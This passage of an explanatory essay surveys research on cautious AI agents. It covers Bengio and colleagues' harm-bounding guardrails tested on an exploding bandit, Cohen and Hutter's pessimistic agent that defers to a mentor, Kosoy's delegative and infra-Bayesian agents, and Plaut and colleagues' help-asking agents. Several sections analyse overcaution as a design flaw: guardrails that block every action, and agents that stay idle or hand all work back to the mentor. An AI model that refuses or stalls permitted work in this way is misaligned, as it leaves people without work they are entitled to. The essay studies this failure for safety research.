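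The theories are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote is dangerous if the member who is right is in the minority. But if the guardrail takes the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the danger. The members aren't equally credible, though, so the guardrail should ignore those whose theories fit the data badly.

The guardrail's rule for choosing theories resembles the β rule. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the running example, Good always stays, Mixed stays if α is at most 0.35/0.95 (about 0.37), and Bad stays if α is at most 0.05. A lower α makes the guardrail more pessimistic.

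They prove that if α is below δ times the true theory's starting weight, the true theory stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is then never below the true probability. With a starting weight of 0.5 and 99 per cent assurance, any α under 0.005 is small enough. Cohen and Hutter's agent needed an α of 5 × 10⁻⁹ because it sees only rewards, which might continue after a disaster, so it has to keep a bad twin. The guardrail here only has to keep the true theory, which is assumed to give the right probability of harm.

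Much depends on that assumption. The developers don't have to define harm, but they need a process that produces information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work. They also discuss a theory in which H means "someone recorded harm" instead of "harm happened". While the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so evidence can't distinguish between them. If the record-based theory starts with much more weight, the guardrail needs a low α to keep both.

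Two other bounds each have a drawback. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can take its estimate from the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. After enough observations, this estimate stays at or above the true probability of harm, but the proof doesn't show how many are enough. The second bound works for general data and divides the highest such product by δ times the true theory's starting weight. With δ = 0.01 and a starting weight of 0.5, a theory that has 1 per cent of the weight and predicts certain harm gives a bound of 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

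### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten features, which the agent can see. A hidden pattern determines which features add to the reward. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the agent also learns from each pull about other arms with the same features.

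The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which is the average reward expected from the best arm. An explosion counts as a death and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 pulls. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the arms most likely to cause an explosion. This conflict is deliberate and represents cases such as a company whose profits are at odds with safety.

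The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden patterns. Before every pull, the guardrail blocks each arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a limit C. If it blocks all ten, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared these guardrails:

| How the guardrail estimates the danger | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the true pattern, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths if C was small enough, many at C = 0.1 |
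| By averaging over all theories | No deaths if C was small, frequent deaths and usually less reward than with the true pattern if C was larger |
| From the most alarming theory kept, with α near 1 | Few blocked arms, frequent deaths |
| From the most alarming theory kept, with α near 0 | Almost all arms blocked, few deaths, little reward |
| From the theory with the highest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as α near 0 |

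With α in the middle of its range, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging. In some settings it had more deaths and less reward, and in others the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer an intermediate α to averaging, which is easier to compute.

They also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true probability. When α was large, this happened more often than the proof guarantees. But a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true explosion probability of one half. Its good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, where avoiding an underestimate matters least.

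The choice of C matters as much as α. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk of death on every pull has a 93 per cent chance of dying within 25 pulls. C would have to be about 0.0004 to keep the risk over the whole episode to 1 per cent.

The tests in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* used toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. A realistic system would have to approximate the weights, and Bengio and colleagues expect finding the set of kept theories to be much harder than approximating the weights alone. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, also concludes that his pessimistic agents need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. He offers one for a particular family of statistical models, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, instead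 of with the cube of that amount.

### Can a harm bound reject every action?

It easily can, as the exploding bandit shows. The true pattern starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the proof applies only if α is below that. But an α that low keeps all 1,024 patterns at the start, including the one in which every feature yields reward.

With ten random arms, the explosion threshold is about 4.1. If every feature adds to the reward, an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and about a 13 per cent chance of exploding. At C = 0.1, the guardrail therefore blocks every arm with three or more features. Random arms usually have about five features. In roughly 57 per cent of episodes, all ten arms have at least three, so the episode ends before the first pull.

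Averaged over the patterns, the same three-feature arm has only about a 2 per cent chance of exploding. A guardrail that uses this average blocks all ten arms at the start of fewer than 1 per cent of episodes. With the strict C of 0.0004 and the worst case over all patterns, the agent could pull only an arm with no features, and about 99 per cent of episodes would end immediately.

An agent that is pessimistic about only one question no longer declines to act because of small losses in reward, but it may still decline because it is unsure about that question. More data may help, but only if the guardrail permits some action that gives information about the blocked ones. In the bandit, pulling a two-feature arm helps to show whether those two features yield reward, which can make other arms with those features look safer. An agent with no permitted action learns nothing this way. In a 2025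 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem. They note that some simple theories could label harmless actions as harmful and still fit any amount of data, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour as a possible remedy.

The designer can predict a complete shutdown with a version of the earlier floor test. For each action, the designer checks whether any kept theory puts the probability of harm above C. If every action has such a theory, the guardrail blocks them all.

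When the guardrail rejects every action, the bandit experiment ends the episode, which treats doing nothing as harmless. That is reasonable for a gambling machine but not for a program that controls the gates of a dam. The designer of such a program should have the guardrail estimate the harm from inaction too, and needs a rule for cases where inaction also fails. One such rule is to take the action with the lowest bound on harm. This is maximin again, applied only to harm. It always selects something, but the action it selects may be more dangerous than the designer was willing to accept.

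## Letting the agent ask a mentor

An agent that rejects every action gets no evidence that acting is safe. A mentor, meaning a trusted person or program, can supply that evidence by choosing an action in the agent's place, so that the agent sees the result without having to explore on its own. The designer has to decide when the agent should ask, because it may stay idle if it never asks and saves the mentor no work if it always does.

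### When Cohen and Hutter's agent defers

Cohen and Hutter have their agent compare what the mentor might achieve with what the agent can guarantee. The agent keeps one set of weights for possible worlds and another for policies the mentor might be following. It updates the second set only when the mentor acts. At each step, the agent

1. draws one world and one mentor policy at random, according to their weights;
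2. calculates X, the value of following that policy in that world;
3. calculates Y, the highest floor any policy has over the worlds it keeps under the β rule;
4. draws a positive random number Z, the noise;
5. defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

The last case is called the zero condition. All values lie between 0 and 1.

In the running example, suppose the payoffs are divided by 100 and the agent considers Good, Mixed and Bad. Suppose also that the agent knows the mentor always builds, and that the agent draws the noise uniformly from 0 to 2. Wait gives the agent its best floor, 0.10.

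| World drawn | Probability of drawing it | X | X − Y | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Mixed | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

In Good, for instance, the noise must be below 0.90, which happens 45 per cent of the time. The overall probability that the agent defers is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 36 per cent.

Waiting leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent has the same chance of deferring at every step and first defers at about the third step on average. The mentor then builds, and the payoff shows which world the agent is in. If the world is Good or Mixed, the agent builds from then on. If it is Bad, the demonstration lost 0.10 and the agent goes back to waiting, which is now clearly right. The agent stops deferring in all three cases, because the mentor can no longer do better than the agent's floor.

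The result depends on what the mentor does. If the mentor always waits, X is 0.10 in every world, the agent never defers, and both stay idle. If the mentor always chooses Trial, the agent defers about 8 per cent of the time. One Trial identifies the world, so in Good the agent then builds and earns 1.00, while its mentor would earn 0.30.

Because the agent draws a world at random instead of averaging over all of them, it still sometimes asks the mentor when a gain is unlikely. If Good had a weight of 0.05 and Bad had the rest, the mentor's average value would be 0.05, below the agent's floor of 0.10, so an agent that compared averages would never ask. The agent that draws a world would still defer to the mentor on about one step in 44.

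The agent is not pessimistic about the mentor, and may defer even when it considers a world where the mentor's action is disastrous. Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes. But they see a reason to have the mentor act instead of only supervising. A person may avoid a complicated disaster when acting, yet fail to notice that someone else's actions are leading to one.

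If the agent also considers Doom, every floor is zero and it always defers. Without the zero condition, maximin would leave the choice to a tie-break. Doom cannot keep the agent deferring for long, because the first positive reward refutes it. (Build's payoff of 0 in Bad would have to be slightly positive to fit Cohen and Hutter's assumption about real rewards.)

### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

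Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. They assume that the agent gives some prior weight to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. The noise must also be able to take values arbitrarily close to zero and values above 1. When the noise is above 1, the agent acts for itself unless the zero condition holds.

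The proof of the first result supposes that the mentor's policy remains better by some fixed amount at infinitely many steps:

1. The weights of the true world and the true mentor policy never approach zero. At each of those steps the agent therefore has at least some fixed chance of drawing both, drawing small noise as well, and deferring.
2. For any number k, the agent has repeated chances to defer k times in a row. It learns what k steps of the mentor's policy lead to, and the worlds it keeps come to agree about this.
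3. If the mentor's advantage came from those k steps, the agent could copy them and raise its floor. But it already follows the policy with the highest floor, so the advantage must come later.
4. This holds for every k, yet discounting makes distant rewards almost worthless. If each step's reward is worth 90 per cent of the one before, everything more than 50 steps away adds up to about 0.005 at most. A fixed advantage can't be pushed back forever, so it can't exist.

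The second result follows from the first, because the noise becomes less likely to be smaller than the mentor's possible advantage as that advantage shrinks towards zero. The total number of deferrals may still be infinite. For example, if the agent deferred with probability 1/t at step t, it would defer about seven times on average in the first thousand steps, and the expected total would keep growing without limit.

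The proof also requires that the results of the mentor's actions be evidence about what would happen if the agent took the same actions. Cohen and Hutter's worlds depend on the history of actions, observations and rewards, but not on who chose each action. This rules out a world in which rewards stop the first time the agent acts for itself. If a designer let the worlds depend on who acted, no demonstration by the mentor could refute such a world, and the agent might defer forever.

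### Doing better than the mentor

The simplest example of an agent outdoing its mentor has two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor picks by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1.

An agent that simply alternates between heads and tails shows why. If it discounts by 10 per cent a step, its value just before each tails is about 0.737, below the mentor's 0.75. The first result above rules out falling short like this forever, so the agent has to choose heads more often. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether an extremely pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor. The coin-flip example shows that it need not, because an observer who counts heads will eventually tell them apart.

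The agent only had to choose the better of two actions that the mentor already takes. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action its mentor would never take, provided that its worlds can detect such actions. This is reassuring for safety, but a very pessimistic agent will also forgo any gain that requires such an action.

Cohen and Hutter have no general proof that the agent does better than its mentor. We could also expect an imitation learner, a program that copies what the mentor does, to match the mentor while asking less and less. The argument for preferring the pessimistic agent is informal. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent should exploit patterns that are more than 99 per cent certain given the evidence, and Cohen and Hutter suspect that people overlook such patterns very often. That seems plausible at 99 per cent, but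 guarding against an unprecedented event in the earlier example required β to be 99.9999995 per cent, and people surely overlook fewer patterns with that much certainty.

There is also no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up. The agent is too slow for any complex setting, because Cohen and Hutter's algorithm works through every possible future up to a horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, 10 per cent discounting and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps and the number of futures is about 5 × 10³⁹. Cohen worries in his online post about the agent that nobody may find a practical approximation that keeps the safety results.

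### An advisor who never enters a trap

A designer can get stronger guarantees by assuming more about the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with an agent that has two actions, one good and one leading to a trap, and doesn't know which is which. No policy does well in both the case where the first action is the trap and the case where the second is.

Kosoy lets the agent delegate single actions to an advisor, assuming that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that, in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some number ε. In the two-action problem, delegating once reveals which action is safe.

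Her agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and how the advisor behaves in it. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state, and if one does, it delegates to the advisor. The agent therefore assumes the worst only about whether an action is a trap, and it can still pursue a risky gain if it could recover from the loss.

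In the running example, suppose that building in Bad ruins every later round and that ε is 0.1. If the advisor ever builds, the agent can rule out Bad before it sees the payoff. A long run without building is evidence that building isn't best, because when it is best, the chance that the advisor avoids it 44 times in a row is below 1 per cent.

Regret here is how far the agent's expected value falls short of the best policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is the discount factor, Kosoy's bounds grow or shrink as follows:

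$$\text{regret}\;\propto\;(1-\gamma)^{1/4},\qquad \text{delegations}\;\propto\;(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$$

The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Making it 10,000 times longer divides the bound on regret by 10 and multiplies the typical number of delegations by 10. As the horizon grows, the agent therefore delegates on a rapidly shrinking share of steps, and its performance approaches the best possible even if the advisor is far from optimal.

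The proof applies only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite and the true hypothesis is on the list. Its bound on regret can also be very loose. With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1, and an unspecified constant in the proof set to 1, the bound stays at 1 or more, which guarantees nothing, until the horizon is at least 30 million steps. The agent might learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't show this.

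### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

If there are finitely many states, an agent that runs for long enough can ask about every one, but real agents rarely meet exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must apply what it has learned in one situation to another. Its payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions.

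The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, each situation might be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 20,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and a coin flip determined which. If the agent asks 10,000 times in a million steps, it learns nothing about at least half the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Those 250,000 wrong guesses add up to about a 96 per cent chance of catastrophe if each carries a risk of one in 80,000 on average.

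This example already satisfies an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is worse than doing what the mentor would do now by an amount at most proportional to the difference between the situations. Their positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. This excludes a mentor whose choices follow no pattern across thousands of sections.

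The agent keeps weights for candidate policies. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and adjusts the weights. It also asks when the current situation is too far from every situation where it saw the mentor take the action it is considering. Adjusting the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each one can be.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible actions. The agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment. The paper proves that the agent's average regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer.

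They measure regret against the mentor rather than the best policy, and start the mentor and the agent in the same state. So if the agent crashes a car at step 10, the crash counts against it at every later step too. Cohen and Hutter instead compare the two policies from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent that has already ruined everything can still match its mentor. They need their separate result on unprecedented events to guard against this.

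These bounds depend heavily on n, the number of features needed to describe a situation. The table shows how they scale over a run of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Share of steps spent asking (2024) | Added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor (2024) | Average regret compared with the mentor (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
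| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 0.53 |

With ten features, the run would have to be about four trillion times longer to halve the bound on the rate of asking. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent in a more orderly environment may need much less help. But a designer can't use these bounds to show that the agent will soon work alone.

Some experimental evidence supports asking for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, examines agents that may pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. It reports that asking for help when uncertain mostly reduces the problem, but that the methods used so far have substantial weaknesses.

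### Does a very pessimistic agent just hand its work back?

One objection is that the mentor hides the agent's inaction rather than fixing it, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent will defer whenever it would otherwise have done nothing. Cohen and Hutter prove that deferrals eventually become rare, which answers the objection in the long run, but their construction supports it for the early steps.

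In the earlier setting, 1 − β is 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the true world keeps a weight of 0.5. One bad twin of the true world predicts that all rewards will stop at step 1,000, whatever anyone does, and no earlier observation can refute it. If the agent still considers this twin at step 1,000, every policy has a floor of zero and the agent has to defer. The next reward refutes the twin, but another twin predicts that rewards will stop at step 1,001.

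How long this goes on depends on the prior. Suppose again that each extra binary digit in a world's description halves its weight, and that the description uses two digits for every binary digit of the step number, so that a program can tell where the number ends. The agent then considers the relevant twin at every step up to 8,191, and the mentor has to do all the work until then. That takes a little over two hours if a step lasts a second, or 22 years if it lasts a day. With β = 0.9999, the same calculation gives only 63 steps. A designer could try to leave these twins out, but would have to keep the ones that guard against real disasters.

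Handing work back is still better than doing nothing if the mentor is competent. An agent that always defers earns what the mentor would have earned, so the drawback is that it uses the mentor's time. That may matter little if the mentor is an existing program that designers already trust and want to improve, but it matters much more if the mentor is a surgeon who has to stand by for every operation.

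Kosoy's agent can't satisfy its guarantee by delegating everything. Suppose all the actions are safe but some yield more reward than others. An advisor who picks at random then meets both of Kosoy's conditions if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegates to this advisor does no better than random choice, so its regret never approaches zero. To meet the guarantee, the agent has to learn which actions are best and take them itself. The sceptic's objection therefore fails under Kosoy's assumptions, but it holds in Plaut and colleagues' unlearnable example, where the agent has to keep asking on a substantial share of steps or accept near-certain catastrophe.

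## Assuming the worst only of what cannot be learned

The guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's delegating agent hold only if the true world is among those the agent considers. That condition fails when the world is more complicated than any model the agent can compute. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, relaxes the condition by letting each hypothesis describe only part of the world. The agent gives the hypotheses ordinary probabilities and assumes the worst only about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. This removes much of the inaction, though Kosoy and Appel didn't design it for that purpose.

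### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

In her interview on AXRP, Kosoy imagines a world that is just an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with nothing specified about the odd-numbered ones. Formally, this hypothesis is the convex set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can't represent this, because each of its hypotheses is a single distribution, which has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too. Averaging over the whole set doesn't help, since the average is also a single distribution. If the odd bits come from a process too complex for the agent to compute, all its hypotheses are wrong about them. According to Kosoy, such an agent is mistakenly certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

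Write ζᵢ for the prior weight of hypothesis i and Cᵢ for its set of distributions. The value of an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_i \zeta_i\ \min_{p\in C_i}\ \sum_w p(w)\,u(a,w)$$

With a single hypothesis, this is maximin over a credal set. If every set contains only one distribution, it is ordinary expected payoff.

In the running example, let the hypothesis "normal" have a weight of 0.9 and allow only Good and Mixed. Let "anything" have a weight of 0.1 and allow all four worlds, including Doom.

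| Action | Lowest payoff under "normal" | Lowest payoff under "anything" | Value | Value if "anything" excludes Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Trial | 20 | 0 | 18 | 18.8 |
| Build | 60 | 0 | 54 | 54 |

The agent builds even though it takes Bad into account, which alone kept the plain maximin agent waiting. If "anything" excludes Doom, the agent builds whenever "normal" has a weight above 1/6. At a weight of exactly 1/6, all three actions are worth 10, and at lower weights the agent waits.

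For a single choice, this is still Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The two hypotheses can be merged into one credal set by averaging a distribution from each, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The resulting set contains every distribution that gives Good and Mixed a combined probability of at least 0.9. The prior is therefore a way for the designer to choose the credal set, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not specify.

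Over many rounds, the prior also makes the agent willing to explore. In the 100-round version without Doom, always waiting is worth 1,000. If "normal" has weight z, one Trial followed by the best action is worth 5,960z + 998(1 − z), which is more than 1,000 once z exceeds about 0.0004. Building first is the better opening when z is above 1/6. The plain maximin agent never runs the Trial, but the agent with a prior runs it even if it gives "normal" a weight of one in a thousand.

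### Hopeless worlds and meteors

Suppose an agent is playing a gambling machine and a meteor might come through the ceiling. If the meteor makes every action worth the same, a hypothesis that allows for it adds the same amount to every action's score and can't affect the choice. A meteor that brought everyone lasting bliss regardless of what the agent did wouldn't affect the choice either.

Even if there is a meteor, something may still be worth doing, such as saying goodbye to one's family. In the table below, one hypothesis is that there is no meteor and the other is that there may or may not be one.

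| Plan | Payoff without the meteor | Payoff with the meteor | Value with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Spend the time on goodbyes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Phone home, then gamble | 49.9 | 4 | 47.6 |

An agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor has only the second hypothesis. Its floors for the three plans are 0, 5 and 4, so it chooses the long goodbyes. An agent that also holds the first, meteor-free hypothesis makes a quick call and then gambles. It would choose the long goodbyes only if it gave the first hypothesis a weight below about 2 per cent. The second hypothesis still influences its choice, but only in proportion to that hypothesis's weight and to the difference the choice would make if the hypothesis were true.

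But the agent's choice can depend on which hypothesis the designer puts a hopeless world in. Suppose "normal" has a weight of only 0.1 and "anything" excludes Doom. The scores are then 10 for Wait, 9.2 for Trial and 6 for Build, so the agent waits. If the designer adds Doom to "anything", every action's worst case under that hypothesis becomes 0, and Bad no longer affects the scores. They become 1, 2 and 6, so the agent builds. Adding a world where the agent's choice makes no difference has again moved it from its most timid action to its boldest, as it did when maximin broke ties by expected payoff.

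Giving Doom its own hypothesis avoids this. If Doom takes a tenth of each other hypothesis's weight, all three scores shrink by a tenth and the agent still waits. In general, a disaster the agent can't avoid should not share a hypothesis with one it can.

### Betting on bits that nobody can model

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put a harder case to Kosoy, in which the even bits of a sequence come from a fair coin and the odd bits from another agent. Nobody can model that agent exactly, but there is reason to suspect that it chooses 1 slightly more often than 0. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1, but an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits never bets on them because, whatever the bet, it considers a distribution under which it is sure to lose.

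The solution is to give the agent a second, more informative hypothesis. Suppose that under this hypothesis each odd bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.6, whatever came before. The agent can stake one unit at even odds on each of 1,000 odd bits. A single bet that a bit is 1 has a lowest expected payoff of 0.2 under the informative hypothesis and −1 under the first, so the agent would accept it only if the informative hypothesis had a weight above 5/6.

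The agent can do much better by betting until it is 10 down and then stopping. If the odd bits are chosen to make it lose, this policy loses 10. Under the informative hypothesis, the chance of ever falling 10 behind is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, so the policy gains at least 196 on average. It is therefore worth adopting if the informative hypothesis has a weight above about 5 per cent.

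This result requires the agent to have the second hypothesis. If its only hypothesis leaves the odd bits unspecified, the agent will forgo the gain forever, even if every odd bit is 1.

### Remembering what did not happen

Kosoy explained on AXRP that the obvious way to learn from evidence, updating every distribution in a set separately, makes an agent inconsistent over time, because it may prefer one policy before seeing the evidence and another afterwards. For instance, when a fair coin chose between Elga's two bets, the maximin agent wanted to accept before the toss but refused after it.

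An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the reversal by keeping two numbers for each distribution. The first is the probability the distribution gave the evidence, which scales down the influence of distributions that predicted badly. The second is an offset, the contribution to expected payoff from branches the evidence has ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this update that a computer can run.

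Suppose the coin has landed and the agent is offered bet A. Under a distribution that gives H a probability of q, accepting is now worth

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12(15-25q)}_{\text{bet A, now on offer}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(25q-10)}_{\text{bet B, had the coin landed otherwise}}=2.5$$

If the agent refuses, only the second term remains, which is −3.75 when q is 0.1, the lowest value the agent considers. The agent therefore accepts, as planned. Its offset works as a hedge, just as already holding A made B attractive in the original sequence.

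Elga would object that nothing the agent cares about depends on a bet it was never offered. Kosoy answers a similar complaint by saying that one could equally ask why a Bayesian's present opinions should match its past ones. A designer who wants a learning guarantee has to state it in terms of the agent's starting beliefs, so an algorithm built to meet it should stay consistent with them. That is a good reason for a designer to build the agent this way, but it doesn't settle whether a person in Sally's position would be irrational to refuse.

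### What the agent is guaranteed

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes the guarantee precise for an agent that chooses an action in each of T rounds. A hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of distributions over results. It counts as true if, in every round and whatever happened before, the actual distribution of results belongs to the set for the chosen action. The distribution may change from round to round and may depend on the agent's past behaviour.

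Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under a true hypothesis. The agent's regret against that hypothesis is

$$T\cdot\max_a f(a)\;-\;\text{expected total reward}$$

taken in the least favourable environment for which the hypothesis is true. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps this regret below a constant times T to a power smaller than 1, whichever hypothesis is true. The average shortfall per round then goes to zero. The agent ends up earning at least as much per round as it could have secured by knowing the hypothesis from the start.

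Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the guarantee holds for each of them. If the actual world in the running example is Mixed, "normal" and "anything" are both true. Without Doom, "anything" guarantees only the 10 from waiting, but "normal" guarantees 60, so the agent's average reward must approach 60 or more. Even an agent that assumes the worst therefore eventually benefits from a helpful regularity in the world if a hypothesis on the list captures it.

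The agent can't learn some things. Suppose it has to guess coin flips. Under one hypothesis, the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, so the agent can learn from past flips and soon guesses well. Under another, each flip can have a different bias, so the agent learns nothing about the next flip even from a thousand past ones. Under this second hypothesis, it stays pessimistic unless the flips also fit some more informative hypothesis.

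Appel and Kosoy's measure of regret is also lenient. It compares the agent's performance with the best worst-case value under the hypothesis, not with the best action in the actual world, so an agent can have no regret by this measure and still miss a large gain in every round. Kosoy (2024), *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, first proposed the measure for choices of this kind and described the weaker notion of regret as a trade-off for making weaker assumptions about the world.

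### Traps and bad priors remain

The guarantee assumes that the agent can learn without risking lasting harm. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, each round or episode starts afresh, so a bad choice loses at most one round's reward. In a world with traps, the agent might have no safe way to discover which hypothesis was true. Kosoy treats traps as a separate problem, and an advisor like the one in her delegative agent is a possible remedy. When Cohen pointed out that her decision rule closely resembled his own, she replied that his agent uses pessimism to avoid traps and assumes that the true world is on its list of hypotheses. Her agent does not make that assumption and does not address traps.

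The prior can also bring the inaction back. Suppose that under one hypothesis, taking any action except Wait makes the reward 0 in that round and all later ones, and that the remaining weight is on "normal". If the first hypothesis has weight h, Build is worth 60(1 − h) per round against 10 for Wait, so the agent waits whenever h is above 5/6. A longer future doesn't change this, because under that hypothesis a single action other than Wait ends all rewards. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior made an ordinary Bayesian agent inactive in the same way.

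A hypothesis like this with a weight of one in a million would stop a plain maximin agent but would have almost no effect on an infra-Bayesian one, which takes the weight into account. The designer's main job therefore shifts from listing possible disasters to including useful, informative hypotheses with reasonable weight.

### Why the worst case?

Shah also asked why the agent should assume the worst within a hypothesis. As far as he could tell, assuming the best would lead to the same results if Kosoy and Appel adjusted the rest of the theory to match. Risk aversion is the obvious defence of the worst case, but human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning, and none of the results seemed to depend on it. He wondered whether the important step was to stop averaging over the open part of a hypothesis, in which case many other rules might work.

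Kosoy replied that the purpose of worst-case reasoning is to provide a guarantee. If a class of hypotheses is learnable and one of them is true, a sufficiently far-sighted agent obtains at least the value that the true hypothesis guarantees. She saw no similar guarantee for best-case reasoning.

An example supports her. Suppose that under some hypothesis Trial always yields 40, while Build yields anything from 0 to 100. An agent that assumes the best case will choose Build. If Build then yields 0 in every round, the result is still consistent with the hypothesis, so the agent has no reason to stop and may get nothing forever. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist avoided this problem because each of its worlds implied definite predictions, so a failed prediction ruled that world out.

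Kosoy had two further arguments. First, she mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, virtually any guarantee a designer might want corresponds to maximin for some hypothesis. (She has said much the same of minimising the largest regret, provided the hypotheses may depend on the agent's utilities.) Second, by a known mathematical duality, a very wide range of risk-averse attitudes can be expressed as worst-case reasoning over some set of distributions.

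Shah was not fully satisfied by the duality because it only finds some set that would rationalise the behaviour, and he thought the set should reflect the facts of the situation. Kosoy suggested reading a convex set as a conditional promise, which gives a lower limit on the agent's expected payoff if the true distribution is in the set and guarantees nothing otherwise.

Her reply seems right for a designer who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the guarantee is always worth the missed wins. If a hypothesis leaves Build's payoff anywhere between 39 and 1,000, the agent takes the 40 from Trial every time. No theorem about worst cases can make that attractive to someone who would gladly risk losing 1 for a chance to gain up to 960.

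### How quickly such an agent can learn

Kosoy illustrates her 2024 framework with a small town. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An algorithm sets the traffic lights each day. It can learn the expected number of leisure trips, which is constant. But it has no model of how those trips divide between the beach and the cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves.

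The third road meets each of the other two at a separate junction, and the algorithm sets the lights at each junction independently. A longer green light for leisure drivers means a longer red one for the third road. Suppose each light can last from 10 to 60 seconds, and there are 16 leisure trips for every trip on the third road. The best worst-case choice gives leisure drivers 10 seconds of red and 20 of green at both junctions. The total wait for one trip on the third road and 16 leisure trips then averages 40 seconds, however the leisure trips are split between the other two roads.

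If the algorithm could predict that everyone would go to the beach, it could lengthen the beach road's green light to about 30 seconds. At the cinema junction, it could give the third road 60 seconds of green and 10 of red. The total would fall to about 32 seconds. But the algorithm learns only how much traffic to expect and assumes the worst about where it will go, so it misses that reduction on a run of sunny days.

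For hypotheses built from linear constraints like these, Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows roughly as the square root of N, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round. Appel and Kosoy improve the bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class instead of the square of that number. They also work out which classes are learnable. Roughly, the loss from confusing the true hypothesis with a similar one has to shrink fast enough as the two become harder to tell apart, and the agent has to be able to estimate the results of its actions well.

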